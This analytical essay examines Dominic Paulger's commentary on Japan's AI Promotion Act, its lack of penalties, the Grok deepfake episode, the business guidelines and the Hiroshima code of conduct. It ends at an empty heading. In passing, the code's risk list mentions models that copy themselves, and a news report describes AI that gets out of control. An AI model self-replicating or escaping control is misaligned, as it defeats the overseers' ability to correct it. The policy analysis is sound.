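# Dominic Paulger on Japan's AI Promotion Act and its soft-law approach to AI governance

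## Dominic Paulger's work on Japan and the rules he analyses

Japan governs artificial intelligence mainly through official advice. Two ministries publish voluntary guidelines for businesses, and a statute of May 2025, the AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025), sets national AI policy without penalties for companies that don't comply. Binding duties come mostly from other laws, especially the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), which the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) enforces. Dominic Paulger, a policy researcher in Singapore, has examined this arrangement in two English-language texts, a May 2024 report that compares Japan with four other Asia-Pacific countries and a 2025 post on the Act.

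### Paulger and the Future of Privacy Forum

Paulger is Deputy Director for Asia-Pacific and China at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit that works on data protection and AI policy. According to his FPF biography, he previously worked on the Global Public Policy team at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, where he developed "strategic advocacy positions" and materials to educate policymakers about data and the digital economy in Asia. He was also a research assistant at the Asian Business Law Institute, where he contributed to a study of the rules for transferring personal data across Asian borders, and he holds a law degree from Singapore Management University. The publications listed in his biography at the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, include a 2022 comparison of the legal grounds for processing personal data in 14 jurisdictions.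 He worked on comparative data protection law before turning to Japan's AI rules, and neither biography lists legal practice in Japan.

The lawyer Christopher Wolf founded the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) in 2008, and it has offices in Washington, Brussels and Singapore. FPF's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) describes it as "membership-focused" and as a public voice for "balanced, technology-optimistic policy". According to its list of membership levels, fees start at $15,000 a year for start-ups and non-profits. A level that includes a seat on the advisory board costs $35,000, and the top level costs $100,000 or more and lets companies consult FPF staff on their internal programmes and get strategic guidance from its leaders on public policy. FPF also receives grants from the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, and the Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative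 support its work on young people's privacy. Staff of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sit on the leadership council of its Center for AI, alongside academics, a state senator and a member of the Italian data protection authority.

FPF stated in *About FPF* (2022) that it is "not the policy voice of any group of companies" and that it keeps complete control over its written reports. Its corporate funding matters more for emphasis than for accuracy, since readers can check most of what Paulger writes against the legal text. He writes largely for companies that must plan compliance in several countries. He pays close attention to the burden each law puts on them and gives less space to what a person harmed by an AI system could do about it.

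### How Paulger made the two texts

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, FPF's Asia-Pacific office began the project that led to Paulger's *Navigating Governance Frameworks for Generative AI Systems in the Asia-Pacific* (2024). The report is mostly a study of documents and covers Australia, China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Paulger goes through each government's early responses to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request), then the existing laws that might apply. An appendix summarises the main texts for each country, including four for Japan.

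He also drew on two roundtables with regulators, companies, academics and civil society groups. FPF held the first in person in July 2023, jointly with Singapore's data protection authority, and the second online in October. Both ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. The rule helps officials and company lawyers speak freely, but it also means readers can't tell whose concerns shaped the report. FPF launched the report on 23 May 2024 at an event with the South Korean law firm Lee & Ko (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024).

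Paulger confined the report to the general rules for private organisations. He left out public bodies, sector rules in fields such as healthcare and finance, and intellectual property. These are large omissions for Japan, because a company that used the report as a full list of its duties there would miss some of the hardest ones. In *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Ichikawa (2025) writes that the Japanese government does consider binding rules for specific sectors. Changes to road safety law, for instance, allowed driverless vehicles on public roads in 2020. Ichikawa also finds active legal debate over generative AI and copyright.

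The 2025 post, *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, is shorter and was written more quickly. FPF published it on its website in about July 2025, the month of the accompanying *Comparative table* (2025) and only weeks after parliament passed the Act. The post develops an earlier analysis of the bill that FPF had shared only with its members. Two interns, Darren Ang and James Jerin Akash, helped with the first draft. Paulger warns that his summary relies on an English machine translation, which may contain mistakes, and tells readers who need legal advice to consult a lawyer practising in Japan.

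That warning matters because much in Japanese law of this kind depends on the strength of a verb. Paulger gives the Japanese for the main legal concepts, so readers of the language can check them. However, the Japanese title he gives for the Act ends in 法律案要綱 ("outline of a bill"), which refers to a summary of the draft, not the enacted law. It may be left over from the earlier analysis. The error hardly matters for understanding the Act in broad terms, but anyone who needs the exact wording of a duty will need to consult the statute.

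### The same ends by lighter means

Paulger mainly argues that Japan wants much the same from AI as other jurisdictions do but uses lighter tools to get it. In the 2025 post, he compares the Act with the European Union's AI Act and South Korea's AI Framework Act, and concludes that all three aim for responsible development and use of AI but differ in how they pursue it. The EU relies on detailed rules and heavy fines. South Korea puts specific duties on generative AI and on "high-impact" systems, such as those in healthcare and energy. Japan relies on guidance and cooperation. As evidence of the common aim, Paulger points to values he finds stated or implied in all three laws, including transparency, fairness and safety. Governments had already worked these out together in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and in the G7.

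This is convincing for the stated values but less so for the priorities among them. Paulger himself says the primary goal of the Japanese Act is economic growth, while the EU's is to protect fundamental rights, health and safety. Ichikawa offers a rough measure of this gap before the generative AI boom. About 2.5 percent of the sentences in Japan's 2022 AI strategy dealt with governance, against 24 percent in the British strategy of 2021, which is a fair comparison and a nearly tenfold difference. The figure for a 2020 EU white paper was 65 percent, but that proves little because a white paper and a national strategy are different kinds of document.

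Paulger also argues that the Act kept Japan's older soft-law approach and gave it a basis in statute. His argument relies on four terms.

Soft law means guidelines, codes and official advice that shape conduct but are not legally binding. Ichikawa thinks the method may work in Japan because most businesses there accept such norms as part of the customary relationship between government and industry. But Ichikawa also notes that guidelines often do not reach small and medium-sized firms, and that malicious actors ignore them.

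Japan's approach may be less soft in practice than its legal form suggests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a comparative study that classifies AI rules by their legal form, counts no hard law among Japan's five instruments. Yet a Japanese interviewee told the researchers that businesses understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The pressure comes through sourcing, bidding and procurement, so a firm that wants government contracts has reason to comply whatever the legal status of the text. This is one person's account, but the researchers' coding fits it. They classed every positive provision in Japan's 2026 government procurement guideline as a requirement or an enforcement law, although the guideline creates no legally enforceable duty. Public procurement was outside the scope of the 2024 report, so Paulger was poorly placed to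 see this channel.

The AI Promotion Act is a basic law (*kihonhō*), a type of Japanese statute that sets principles and policy direction and leaves detailed rules to later measures. Paulger translates the term as "fundamental law". The Act can still lead to stricter rules, because Article 10 directs the government to take legislative and financial action on AI. The law firm White & Case, in *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, reads this as room for more specific laws if they become desirable.

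A duty to endeavour (*doryoku gimu*), common in Japanese legislation, is a statutory duty to make reasonable efforts, with no penalty for failure. Under the AI Promotion Act, businesses have a duty to endeavour to cooperate with government measures. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, also identifies cooperation as businesses' only obligation under the Act.

Agile governance is the Japanese government's view that rules for fast-moving technology should be flexible and that officials should revise them often. Paulger reports the reasoning that rigid rules made in advance soon go out of date and may hold back innovation in the meantime. For example, the ministries treat the business guidelines of April 2024 as a "living document" and had updated them twice by March 2025, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research, in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*. Few parliaments could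 amend a statute that quickly. But companies have to keep checking which version of the guidelines is current.

Paulger is not quite consistent about how much the Act changed. Early in the 2025 post he calls it a "significant transition" from soft law to a formal legislative framework, and he later groups it with the EU and South Korean laws as "hard law". Elsewhere he says it builds on the voluntary guidelines. Inoue and Kamata (2025), lawyers working in Japan, call the Act itself non-binding in *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI* and treat it as one of three pillars, alongside the business guidelines and official guidance on interpretation. Paulger's description of the Act as building on the guidelines is the better one, because Parliament gave the policy a legal form and set up government structures to run it but left the demands on companies about the same.

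### From principles to a statute

The main steps in the sequence, drawn largely from the chronologies of Ichikawa and Paulger, are these:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | The Cabinet Office publishes the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI |
| January 2022 | The economy ministry (METI) issues guidelines on putting AI principles into practice |
| June 2023 | The PPC issues notices on generative AI services |
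| December 2023 | The G7, under Japan's presidency, issues the policy framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, its initiative on advanced AI |
| April 2024 | METI and the communications ministry publish the AI Guidelines for Business |
| 28 May 2025 | The Diet, Japan's parliament, passes the AI Promotion Act |
| 2026 | An amendment to the APPI addresses consent for some AI research |

According to Paulger, most of the Act took effect on 4 June 2025. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives 1 September 2025 as the date it was fully in force.

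In a report that FPF launched in May 2024, Paulger concluded that most policymakers in the five jurisdictions did not appear to be seeking binding rules for generative AI. He named China as the key exception and noted that South Korea had a general AI bill pending. South Korea passed its law in December 2024, and Japan passed its own in May 2025.

In February 2024 a project team of the governing Liberal Democratic Party outlined a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to notify and report to the government. Ichikawa suggests that the party wanted less to reduce risks at home than to avoid criticism of Japan as a country with inadequate laws. The outline is not among the four Japanese documents in Paulger's appendix, perhaps because it was a party proposal and not government policy. The Cabinet Office set up a study group on AI legislation in July 2024, and by the time the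 group published its interim report on 4 February 2025, opinion had shifted towards lighter regulation. In *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, CSIS found the interim report's vision of regulation very different from that of two government reports from the first half of 2024.

Japanese officials thus leaned towards binding rules and then away from them within about a year, and the bill that reached parliament came from the later phase. Paulger's 2024 finding held up rather well on binding rules, since the Act has no penalties and businesses are asked only to endeavour to cooperate. The finding would have been wrong if read as a forecast that Japan would pass no AI statute.

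Paulger was more cautious the second time. He expected a minimal compliance burden "in the immediate term" and called the Act the beginning of the conversation, since the government still had to write the national AI plan that the Act requires. Data protection rules were also changing. In July 2025, Paulger's colleague Josh Lee Kok Thong told a conference in Singapore that regulators in Japan and South Korea were considering wider legal grounds for processing personal data, partly to make more of it available for training AI (Ang and Akash, *FPF at PDP Week 2025*). According to the trade site Tech Jack Solutions, the resulting Japanese amendment removes the need for opt-in consent in certain AI research. In the 2024 report, Paulger had singled out data protection law as a key source of binding obligations for generative AI, so the amendment affects the part of Japan's framework that required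 the most of companies.

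## Working out what the AI Promotion Act requires and how it is enforced

Of the AI Promotion Act's 28 articles, only Article 7 is in substance addressed to businesses, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter on Japan's AI legislation from a network of law firms. Most of the others set out how the government should support AI research and use. Paulger describes this design well, but he misreports the wording of Article 7 and relies on press reports for his claim about an enforcement power that the Act does not mention.

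### What the Act is for and what it covers

Under Article 1, the Act aims to improve citizens' lives and develop the economy soundly. In his 2025 post for the Future of Privacy Forum, Paulger connects the Act with weak private investment in AI, for which Japan ranked 12th in the world in a Stanford University index published in 2024. Public anxiety was another motive. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）* (2025), a set of drafting notes for the government lawyers who vet bills, cites a poll from spring 2024. About 80 percent of people who had used AI felt more hope than worry about its spread, while about 70 percent of those who had not used it felt more worry. The drafters concluded that the government had to calm such fears to increase AI use. The poll doesn't show that fear keeps people from using AI, because people may also worry less once they have tried it. But the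 drafters' concern helps explain why a law to promote AI also deals with misuse.

Article 2 defines "AI-related technology" by what it does. The term covers the technology needed to replace human cognition, inference and judgement by artificial means, and the information systems that use it to turn inputs into outputs. The Cabinet Office's notes give machine learning and language processing as examples, along with chips that speed up training, tools for cleaning training data and watermarks that identify AI-generated content. The drafters mainly had general-purpose AI in mind, but the wording does not exclude a system built for one task, such as screening loan applications.

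Paulger points out that Japan did not adopt the OECD's definition of an AI system, which inspired the one in the EU's AI Act. The difference has little effect on companies for now, since the Japanese Act has no risk categories and none of its duties depend on classifying a system precisely. But the Japanese definition may well cover products that the EU's does not.

Paulger counts five principles in Article 3, one per paragraph:

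- AI policy should fit with Japan's existing basic laws on science and on the digital society.
- Japan should keep its own capacity for AI research and make its industry more competitive, with national security in mind.
- Policy should cover every stage from basic research to everyday use.
- Research and use need transparency and other safeguards against misuse.
- Japan should cooperate with other countries and try to lead in doing so.

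The drafters counted four principles in Article 3, because its opening paragraph only links the Act to older laws. Transparency is the principle closest to a safety rule, yet the article does not specify what a company must disclose or to whom. The drafting notes give concrete examples of what the government wanted to prevent. One developer trains a model on virus-writing material so that people without expertise can produce malware. Another knowingly trains on a pirate site and takes no steps to stop the model from producing close copies. The examples for users are cloning voices for fraud and, at work, typing customers' data or trade secrets into a tool without knowing who will receive them.

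### Who must do what

The Act gives duties to five groups. Quotations are from the English translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), on the Japanese government's site Japanese Law Translation.

| Group | Main task | Cooperation with government measures |
|---|---|---|
| National government (Art. 4) | Draw up and carry out AI policy, and use AI in its own work | Not applicable |
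| Local governments (Art. 5) | Draw up and carry out measures suited to their areas | Share roles with the national government |
| Research institutes (Art. 6) | Endeavour to do research, spread the results and train people | "endeavor to cooperate" |
| Businesses (Art. 7) | Endeavour to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries | "must cooperate" |
| Citizens (Art. 8) | Endeavour to understand AI and take an interest in it | "endeavor" to cooperate |

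The Act defines a "utilization business operator" as anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, or to use AI in their business in some other way. One Asia Lawyers interprets this to include a company whose staff merely use generative AI at work. The Act does not mention foreign companies, but the responsible minister told the House of Representatives in April 2025 that it would apply to those that direct their business at people or companies in Japan, for instance by offering AI in Japanese.

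Under Article 7, a business "is to endeavor" to use AI actively, which encourages companies to use more AI and does not restrain them. A stronger provision in the same article says a business "must cooperate with the measures implemented by the national government" and with those of local governments. Japanese Law Translation's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025) gives the Japanese verb as 協力しなければならない, the ordinary form for a mandatory duty.

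Paulger reports that businesses must "endeavor to cooperate" and classes this as a duty to endeavour. That is correct for research institutes and citizens, but the Act requires businesses to cooperate. According to the Cabinet Office, the drafters deliberately made this duty explicit because businesses connect research with the rest of society. The government's one-page summary, Kantei's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*, also uses the mandatory verb. The official English version dates from 22 August 2025, some weeks after Paulger's post, and a machine translation could easily have blurred the two verbs.

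Later in the same post, Paulger writes that the Act "does not impose any direct obligations on private actors", which contradicts his earlier description of cooperation as the "sole direct obligation" on business. He may have meant that the Act sets no specific compliance tasks, such as the risk management plans that South Korea requires, which is true. Article 7 does impose a duty, but it requires nothing until the government adopts a measure that calls for cooperation, and companies face no penalty for refusing. White & Case overstate the duty when they write that businesses must "comply with" government policies, since a company that answers an official survey has cooperated even if it disagrees with the policy behind it. One Asia Lawyers advises companies to decide in advance which department will handle government surveys and hearings.

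Such requests may come from the AI Strategic Headquarters, which the Prime Minister chairs. The Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and all other ministers are members. The headquarters drafts the national AI plan and coordinates policy across ministries. Under Article 25, it can request documents and explanations from public bodies and, where "particularly necessary", ask anyone else to cooperate. It cannot enter a company's premises or fine it, as a regulator might.

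### How far Article 16 goes

The enforcement route, such as it is, runs through Article 16, whose heading is "Research and Study". It has four steps:

1. The government collects information on how people develop and use AI, in Japan and abroad.
2. It analyses cases in which AI research or use, for a wrongful purpose or by an inappropriate method, has infringed citizens' rights and interests.
3. It considers countermeasures.
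4. On the basis of the results it gives businesses and others guidance, advice and information, "or take[s] other necessary measures".

Paulger also writes that, according to Japanese news outlets, the government would probably have authority to publicly name non-compliant businesses after significant infringements. He suggests that this "name and shame" approach could be a powerful deterrent in a country where companies prize their reputation.

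Article 16 does not give the government the power to name businesses publicly. In January 2025, before the bill reached parliament, Jiji Press' *Japan to Disclose Names of Malicious AI Biz* reported that officials were planning a bill that would let the government investigate malicious cases, guide the businesses concerned and then announce their names. The Japanese version, Jiji Press' *悪質事業者名を公表 AI法案、罰則見送り* (2025), adds that the plan left out improvement orders as well as penalties. The text that parliament passed does not mention naming. In August 2026, One Asia Lawyers still had only press reports to cite for the naming power.

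The government could argue that naming companies falls under the broad phrase "other necessary measures", and officials can in any case tell the public what they have asked a company to do. But the Act does not specify when a company might be named or whether it could object first. Paulger rightly hedged the claim when he introduced it, but he then treated naming as part of how the Act works.

Two other features of the article matter more in daily practice. The first is that the government "is to" give guidance where its findings call for it, which is stronger than permission to do so. The second is that the analysis in step two concerns cases where someone has already infringed people's rights. It is less clear whether officials can ask for a report when harm is only likely, a problem that members of a government working group raised in October 2026. A House of Representatives committee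 also resolved that investigations and guidance should protect trade secrets and not put excessive burdens on businesses.

### X, Grok and the first public test

In January 2026, people on the social media platform X were using its AI tool, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people. According to Tokyo Weekender, the broadcaster NHK confirmed several cases involving celebrities in Japan, some of them believed to be minors. On 16 January, Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, announced that the Cabinet Office had asked X to act. Bernama's *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images* (2026), a Kyodo news agency report, states that the government also asked the company to report how it planned to deal with the problem. If nothing improved, the government might issue guidance under the AI law.

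Onoda said X had not replied by then, according to Kaneko's Reuters report, *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images*. Onoda spoke of examining "all possible options, including legal measures". The regulatory news service MLex called this Japan's sternest warning yet (Kwaak, 2026, *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action*).

Onoda named X to announce a request, which is different from the public naming that Jiji had described a year earlier. In the planned procedure, naming would have come after an investigation and guidance, and on 16 January guidance was still only a possibility. The case shows that ministers can put a company under public pressure by holding a press conference, without any naming power.

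It is much harder to credit the Act with a result. Two days before Onoda spoke, Grok's developer xAI announced changes to stop users from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. By then, Britain and Canada were running their own investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily blocked Grok. Kaneko also reports that xAI blocked users from generating images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal", without naming the countries. If a company decides what to block based on local law, a mere request gives it little reason to extend the block to another country.

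The government had made a similar request in 2025, asking OpenAI to make improvements to its video generator Sora over videos that closely resembled Japanese anime. Bernama covers this in one sentence and does not mention Article 16. In both known cases, the government asked an American company for improvements, and neither report describes formal guidance or a sanction.

### Can a law without penalties protect anyone?

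The Grok case adds urgency to the objection that a foreign platform can ignore a request if refusing has no consequences. The Act also gives people whose images have been abused no right to compensation or to have the images removed. Paulger's argument about reputation applies only weakly here. A Japanese manufacturer that sells to the government may fear official criticism, but a platform already facing several governments had less to lose from another rebuke.

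The usual reply is that the Act was never meant to work alone. The government's summary presents it as an addition to criminal law and industry-specific laws. Using a cloned voice to defraud someone is still fraud, and consumer law still applies to a company that misleads customers about an AI product. Victims of fake images may be able to sue over harm to their reputation or unauthorised commercial use of their likeness. In April 2026 the economy ministry published a guide to civil liability for harm caused by AI. According to One Asia Lawyers, it distinguishes systems that assist a person's judgement from those that people rely on in place of it. The APPI, which has its own penalties, covers personal data.

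That reply works for many ordinary harms, though victims must find the culprit and go to court after the damage. It works less well for the companies that build and supply the most capable models. The government's working group on AI legislation came to that view in the autumn of 2026. Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞), in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), reported from the minutes of the group's first meeting, on 28 October, that some members thought Article 16's voluntary information gathering worked in some places but not in others. One pointed out that industry laws mostly govern the use of AI and leave model development and testing without rules. Members also worried that new duties would fall mainly on domestic companies if Japan could not enforce them abroad.

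At the group's second meeting, on 11 November, officials presented a draft with four elements: a duty to take safety measures, reports to the government, official recommendations, and orders backed by penalties. The group also heard from six companies, including NTT, Sakana AI, Google and the Japanese arms of OpenAI and Anthropic. On 27 November a government panel outlined the bill, which would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures to prevent cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), a longer version of the same report, adds that operators would have to report serious incidents and that the government could punish those that disobey its orders. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese report based on Kyodo's, describes the bill's target more broadly,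 as AI that gets out of control or behaves in unintended ways.

The government has yet to finalise the bill and submit it to parliament, so the Act still carries no penalties. Even if the bill passed, it would change little for most companies, because the November draft applies binding rules only to AI above a certain level of capability, and only for specified risks. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover everything else. Officials had not decided what that level would be. The examples of such risks they gave the six companies were cyberattacks and terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials. Unless the final list is wider, the amendment may not help victims of sexualised images.

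### What a breach would cost in Brussels, Seoul and Tokyo

Paulger writes that Japan's AI Promotion Act has no sanctions, unlike South Korea's AI Framework Act and the EU's AI Act. He puts the maximum fine under the South Korean law at KRW 30 million, about USD 21,000. Fines under the EU law range from EUR 7.5 million to EUR 35 million, or from 1 to 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

The EU range covers three tiers, and which one applies depends on the breach. For a large company the ceiling is the higher of the fixed sum and the percentage. For a firm with a turnover of EUR 1 billion, the percentage is higher in every tier:

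| Law and breach | Maximum fine for a firm with EUR 1 billion turnover |
|---|---|
| EU: prohibited practice (EUR 35 million or 7%) | EUR 70 million |
| EU: breach of transparency duties (EUR 15 million or 3%) | EUR 30 million |
| EU: misleading information to authorities (EUR 7.5 million or 1%) | EUR 10 million |
| South Korea | KRW 30 million (about USD 21,000) |
| Japan: the Act as it stands | None |
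| Japan: disobeying an order under the draft amendment | JPY 100 million (about USD 628,000) |

The Japanese figure for the draft amendment comes from an article on a single technology site, *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), which also mentions on-site inspections and prison terms of up to a year. Jiji's reports give no amounts.

If the firm ran a chatbot and failed to tell European users that they were talking to a machine, the middle tier would apply and the maximum fine would be EUR 30 million. If it offered an app that removes the clothes from photographs of people, the top tier would apply, with a maximum of EUR 70 million. In Japan, the Cabinet Office might respond to the same app with a request and perhaps guidance, and any fine or prison term would come from other laws.

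The EU timetable has changed since Paulger wrote. According to One Asia Lawyers, an amending regulation in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The regulation also added the ban on clothes-removal apps, effective 2 December 2026. The EU has therefore delayed much of the burden that Paulger contrasts with Japan's light-touch approach, but has become stricter about the conduct at issue in the Grok case. South Korea's law was due to take effect on 22 January 2026.

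Paulger places South Korea between the EU and Japan. This is right for its duties and its enforcement powers, since a ministry can investigate and issue corrective orders. But its financial penalties put it very close to Japan. Its maximum fine is about 0.002 percent of the example firm's turnover, and Japan's draft amendment would allow a penalty many times larger.

Given these gaps, Paulger asks whether companies will move development to lightly regulated countries, or whether customers will come to prefer "EU-compliant" AI as a mark of trust. He leaves the question open and adds that data, computing power and skilled people also affect where companies invest. The EU's Act can apply to a company with no office in Europe if people there use its system's output, so a developer that moves to Tokyo but keeps its European customers would still have to comply. Moving reduces legal duties only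 for firms that stay out of the EU market, or for work that never leads to a product there. For developers of the most capable models, the bill now in preparation would reduce that advantage.

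## Applying the business guidelines and the Hiroshima code of conduct

The AI Promotion Act requires very little of companies day to day. The practical advice is in voluntary documents, mainly the AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications ministry and the economy ministry (METI) first issued a year before parliament passed the Act.

In his 2025 post, Paulger lists "creating guidelines in line with international standards" among the tasks the Act gives the national government. The government wrote a text for this task that is separate from the business guidelines. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), the AI Strategic Headquarters adopted a guideline under Article 13 of the Act on 19 December 2025. This guideline encourages voluntary efforts by everyone who researches,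 develops or uses AI. The two ministries still update the business guidelines alongside it.

The ministries chose soft law for the same reasons the government gives for agile governance. They want companies to match their precautions to the severity and likelihood of each risk, and warn that a company may lose business if the public finds its efforts inadequate. Inoue and Kamata trace this approach to a Japanese administrative tradition in which officials often prefer "regulation by guidance" to punishment.

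### From the 2019 principles to a single set of guidelines

The guidelines originated in the 2019 Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which name three values (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) and seven principles, including privacy, security and fair competition. These were too general for companies to act on, so in 2022 METI issued governance guidelines with "action targets" and examples of how a business could meet them.

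In April 2024 the ministries merged METI's guidelines with two older sets from the communications ministry, one on AI research and one on AI use. The ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) lists ten common principles. Each business should follow seven itself: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. It should pursue the other three (education, fair competition and innovation) together with the rest of society. The guidelines' main text covers aims and principles, and a long appendix explains how to carry them out.

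Paulger summarised the guidelines just as they were being finished. He notes that METI released the final version in April 2024 but then calls them the "Draft Guidelines". His account is still a good introduction to their structure, though companies should take the wording from version 1.2.

### What the guidelines ask of each role

The ministries divide businesses, including public bodies, into three roles. Developers build and train AI models and adjust them after release. Providers turn AI systems into products and services for others, and business users use them in their work. One company can have several roles. Paulger finds this division clearer than China's rules, which assign responsibilities to "service providers" without separating those who build a model from those who deploy it.

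The table gives four of the recommendations for each role from Paulger's summary.

| Subject | Developer | Provider | Business user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and bias | Control the quality of training data | Check inputs and outputs for bias from time to time | Enter accurate data and watch for bias in prompts |
| Conditions of use | Make sure the system also works under unexpected conditions | Compare the real setting with the one the developer assumed | Stay within the range of uses the provider designed for |
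| Information | Warn providers of foreseeable risks and changes in performance | Tell users that AI is in use and how not to use it | Tell the people concerned when AI output informs a business decision |
| Records | Document data collection, labelling and algorithms so that outsiders can check them | Document the system's architecture and data flows | Keep and use the provider's documents |

Each party depends on information from the one before it. A provider can't compare its setting with the developer's assumptions unless the developer has explained them.

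### An invented case: a hospital's chatbot

Suppose a hospital puts a chatbot on its website to answer patients' questions about preparing for surgery. A software firm built the chatbot on another company's language model. The model company is the developer, the software firm is the provider and the hospital is the business user.

The model company records how it collected and labelled its training data, and warns the software firm that the model can give wrong medical answers. The software firm learns that the model company intended the model for office work, so it tests the chatbot on questions patients typically ask and sets it to refer any question about medication to a nurse. It documents this design and writes the terms of service. The hospital tells patients that they are talking to an AI system, gives them a contact for complaints and keeps the software firm's instructions where staff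 can find them.

If the chatbot wrongly tells a patient to keep taking a blood thinner before an operation, the software firm's documents show how the handover to a nurse should have worked, and the hospital can compare its own use with the instructions on file. The ministries advise developers to keep records for such cases, because any party in the chain may have to explain an incident. They also call it "desirable" to respond to requests for information from people disadvantaged by an AI system's judgements. But the guidelines give the patient no right to see the records. If the model company refuses to share its records, the hospital and the software firm have to rely on their contracts or a court order.

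Each organisation's role depends on how the system is built. According to the ministries' slides of 12 March 2026, a firm that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on its own examples) and then supplies the system is both developer and provider. If the software firm only lets the chatbot look up the hospital's leaflets, the firm remains a provider. If the hospital's own staff connected the chatbot to the model, the hospital would take on the provider's tasks. It would also have to check the rules on medical software and patient confidentiality separately, because Paulger's report doesn't cover healthcare law.

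### The cycle of analysis, goals and review

METI's 2022 guidelines described governance as a cycle. A company analyses the risks, sets goals, and looks for gaps between those goals and its current practice. It closes the gaps, runs the system and has people who did not design it check the results. Then it starts again as conditions change. A company that considered the possible harm minor could decide not to set goals, but had to be ready to explain why.

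The ministries kept this cycle in the business guidelines. The main text of version 1.2 no longer lists gap analysis as a separate step, but it is still part of designing a management system, as it was in 2022. The hospital's goal might be that no patient receives advice on medication without a nurse's approval. If a trial shows that the chatbot answers one in twenty medication questions by itself, the hospital has found a gap. It asks the software firm to fix the handover, repeats the trial and sets a date for the next review.

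In 2022, METI's guidelines also addressed data providers and expected them to tell developers where a dataset came from and what its limits were. The current guidelines exclude data providers and hold whoever develops, provides or uses the AI responsible for the data. This simplifies the scheme, but a developer that buys a dataset now has to secure information about its source and limits by contract.

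### What version 1.2 changed

The first version of the business guidelines dates from 19 April 2024, according to the ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0"* (2024). Version 1.1 followed in March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) still treated version 1.2 as the latest in its summer newsletter.

The main additions concern AI agents and physical AI. The ministries define an AI agent as a system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal". Physical AI takes in information through sensors, works out how to reach an objective set by people, and acts without human intervention. The 12 March draft also required physical action, such as moving or handling objects. The final definition omits this requirement, so on a literal reading it could include systems that sense their surroundings but take no physical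 action.

The March slides list new risks, among them unintended actions, more routes for attackers and the unauthorised transfer of internal data. They also set out new advice for each role:

- Developers should check that a model is authentic and has not been tampered with. They should also bear in mind that the reasons a language model gives for a decision may sound plausible without explaining how it reached it.
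- Providers should build in a point where a person decides, and give an agent only the permissions it needs.
- Business users should regularly check the log of what an agent has done.

If the hospital's chatbot could also change appointments, it would count as an agent. The software firm should give it access to the calendar but not to medical records, and the hospital should review the chatbot's changes.

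At METI's expert panel on 5 March 2026, participants suggested setting out basic ideas on how to divide responsibility between AI agents and people, and covering fail-safe design for physical AI, so that machines break down safely. The list of changes that the ministries presented a week later includes neither suggestion, though it includes the authenticity check, which also came up at the panel. The ministries also postponed detailed coverage of "agentic AI", in which several agents work together, until a later update. Companies that use such systems therefore have little official advice on who is responsible for mistakes.

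### The Hiroshima principles and the code of conduct

The Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started in 2023, produced a G7 policy framework that includes principles and a voluntary code of conduct. Eleven principles are for organisations that develop advanced AI, meaning the most capable foundation models and generative systems. A second set, for all AI actors, applies the same eleven where relevant and adds a twelfth on trustworthy use and digital literacy.

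The code sets out how developers of advanced AI should put the eleven principles into practice. They should test a system at several points before release, publish reports on its abilities and limits, and protect the model's weights (the numerical values that determine how it works) from theft. The code's list of risks to test for, which Paulger reproduces, includes models that copy themselves, offensive cyber capabilities, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Japanese officials planning the amendment to the Act have named some of the same risks, so the amendment may turn part of the voluntary code into law.

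Japan's business guidelines refer to both documents. In version 1.2, the ministries advise businesses involved in any AI system to follow the principles for all AI actors. The heading of that part previously covered only businesses involved in advanced AI. The code is in the material for developers. In the hospital case, all three parties should follow the principles as far as they are relevant, and the model company should also follow the code if its model counts as advanced.

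The G7 agreed in December 2024 on a way for organisations to report how they apply the code, and the scheme started in February 2025. Organisations submit answers voluntarily and the OECD publishes them on its website. The ministries say that 25 organisations had taken part by March 2026, nine of them Japanese companies. The large Japanese share fits Japan's role in starting the process. But 25 is a small number for an international scheme, and the reports are companies' accounts of their own conduct.

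### Could the Hiroshima framework prevent fragmentation?

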